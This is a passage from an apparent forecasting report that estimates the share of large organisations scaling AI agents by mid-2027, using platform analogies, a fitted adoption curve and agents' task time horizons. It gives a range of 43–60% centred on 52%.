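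The third method forecasts uptake from agents' 50% time horizon, which affects how useful they are. Between the two surveys, the horizon rose from a little over 2 hours to about 12, or 2.4 doublings. Over the same period, ln(f / (1 − f)) from Fisher and Pry's formula, where f is the share using agents, rose by 0.59 for large organisations, or about 0.25 per doubling. At that rate, the share would reach about 51% if horizons double a little less than twice in the coming year, and 58% if they double three times.

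| Method | What the forecaster assumes | Share of large organisations scaling agents, mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform analogy | Agents spread as fast as the PC, smartphone or internet | 43–49% |
| Fitted curve | The 2025–26 rise continues towards a ceiling of 60% or 100% | 51–57% |
| Measured drivers | Uptake follows the length of task that agents can finish | 51–58% |

The last two methods agree mostly because both rely on the same rise from 27% to 40%. Smaller organisations could buy the same agents over the same ten months, but their share did not change. Longer task horizons therefore cannot fully explain uptake, and anyone using this method would also have to track what holds smaller organisations back. Cost is probably not the reason, because organisations of different sizes were about equally likely to say that running costs had limited their use. A shortage of staff who can connect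 agents to company systems and check the results is a likelier reason. A regular measure of how often people have to redo an agent's work would help most, and Epoch's figures on editing are a start.

Together, the three estimates suggest that 43% to 60% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue will report scaling agents in at least one function when McKinsey repeats its survey in mid-2027. The most likely figure is 52%, and the result should have about an 80% chance of falling within the range. The low end assumes that agents spread at the PC's pace, and the high end is slightly above the highest of the three estimates to allow for sampling error. The forecast no longer applies if McKinsey changes its definition of an agent or does not run the survey that year.

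A result below 43% would suggest that agents had stalled after their first rush of large customers, as smart speakers did. A result above 60% would mean that large companies were adopting agents considerably faster than households adopted the internet. The figure for smaller organisations has stayed at 22%. If it rises while large organisations carry on as before, agents will have become easier for ordinary companies to run and check, which better scores on METR's tasks cannot show.
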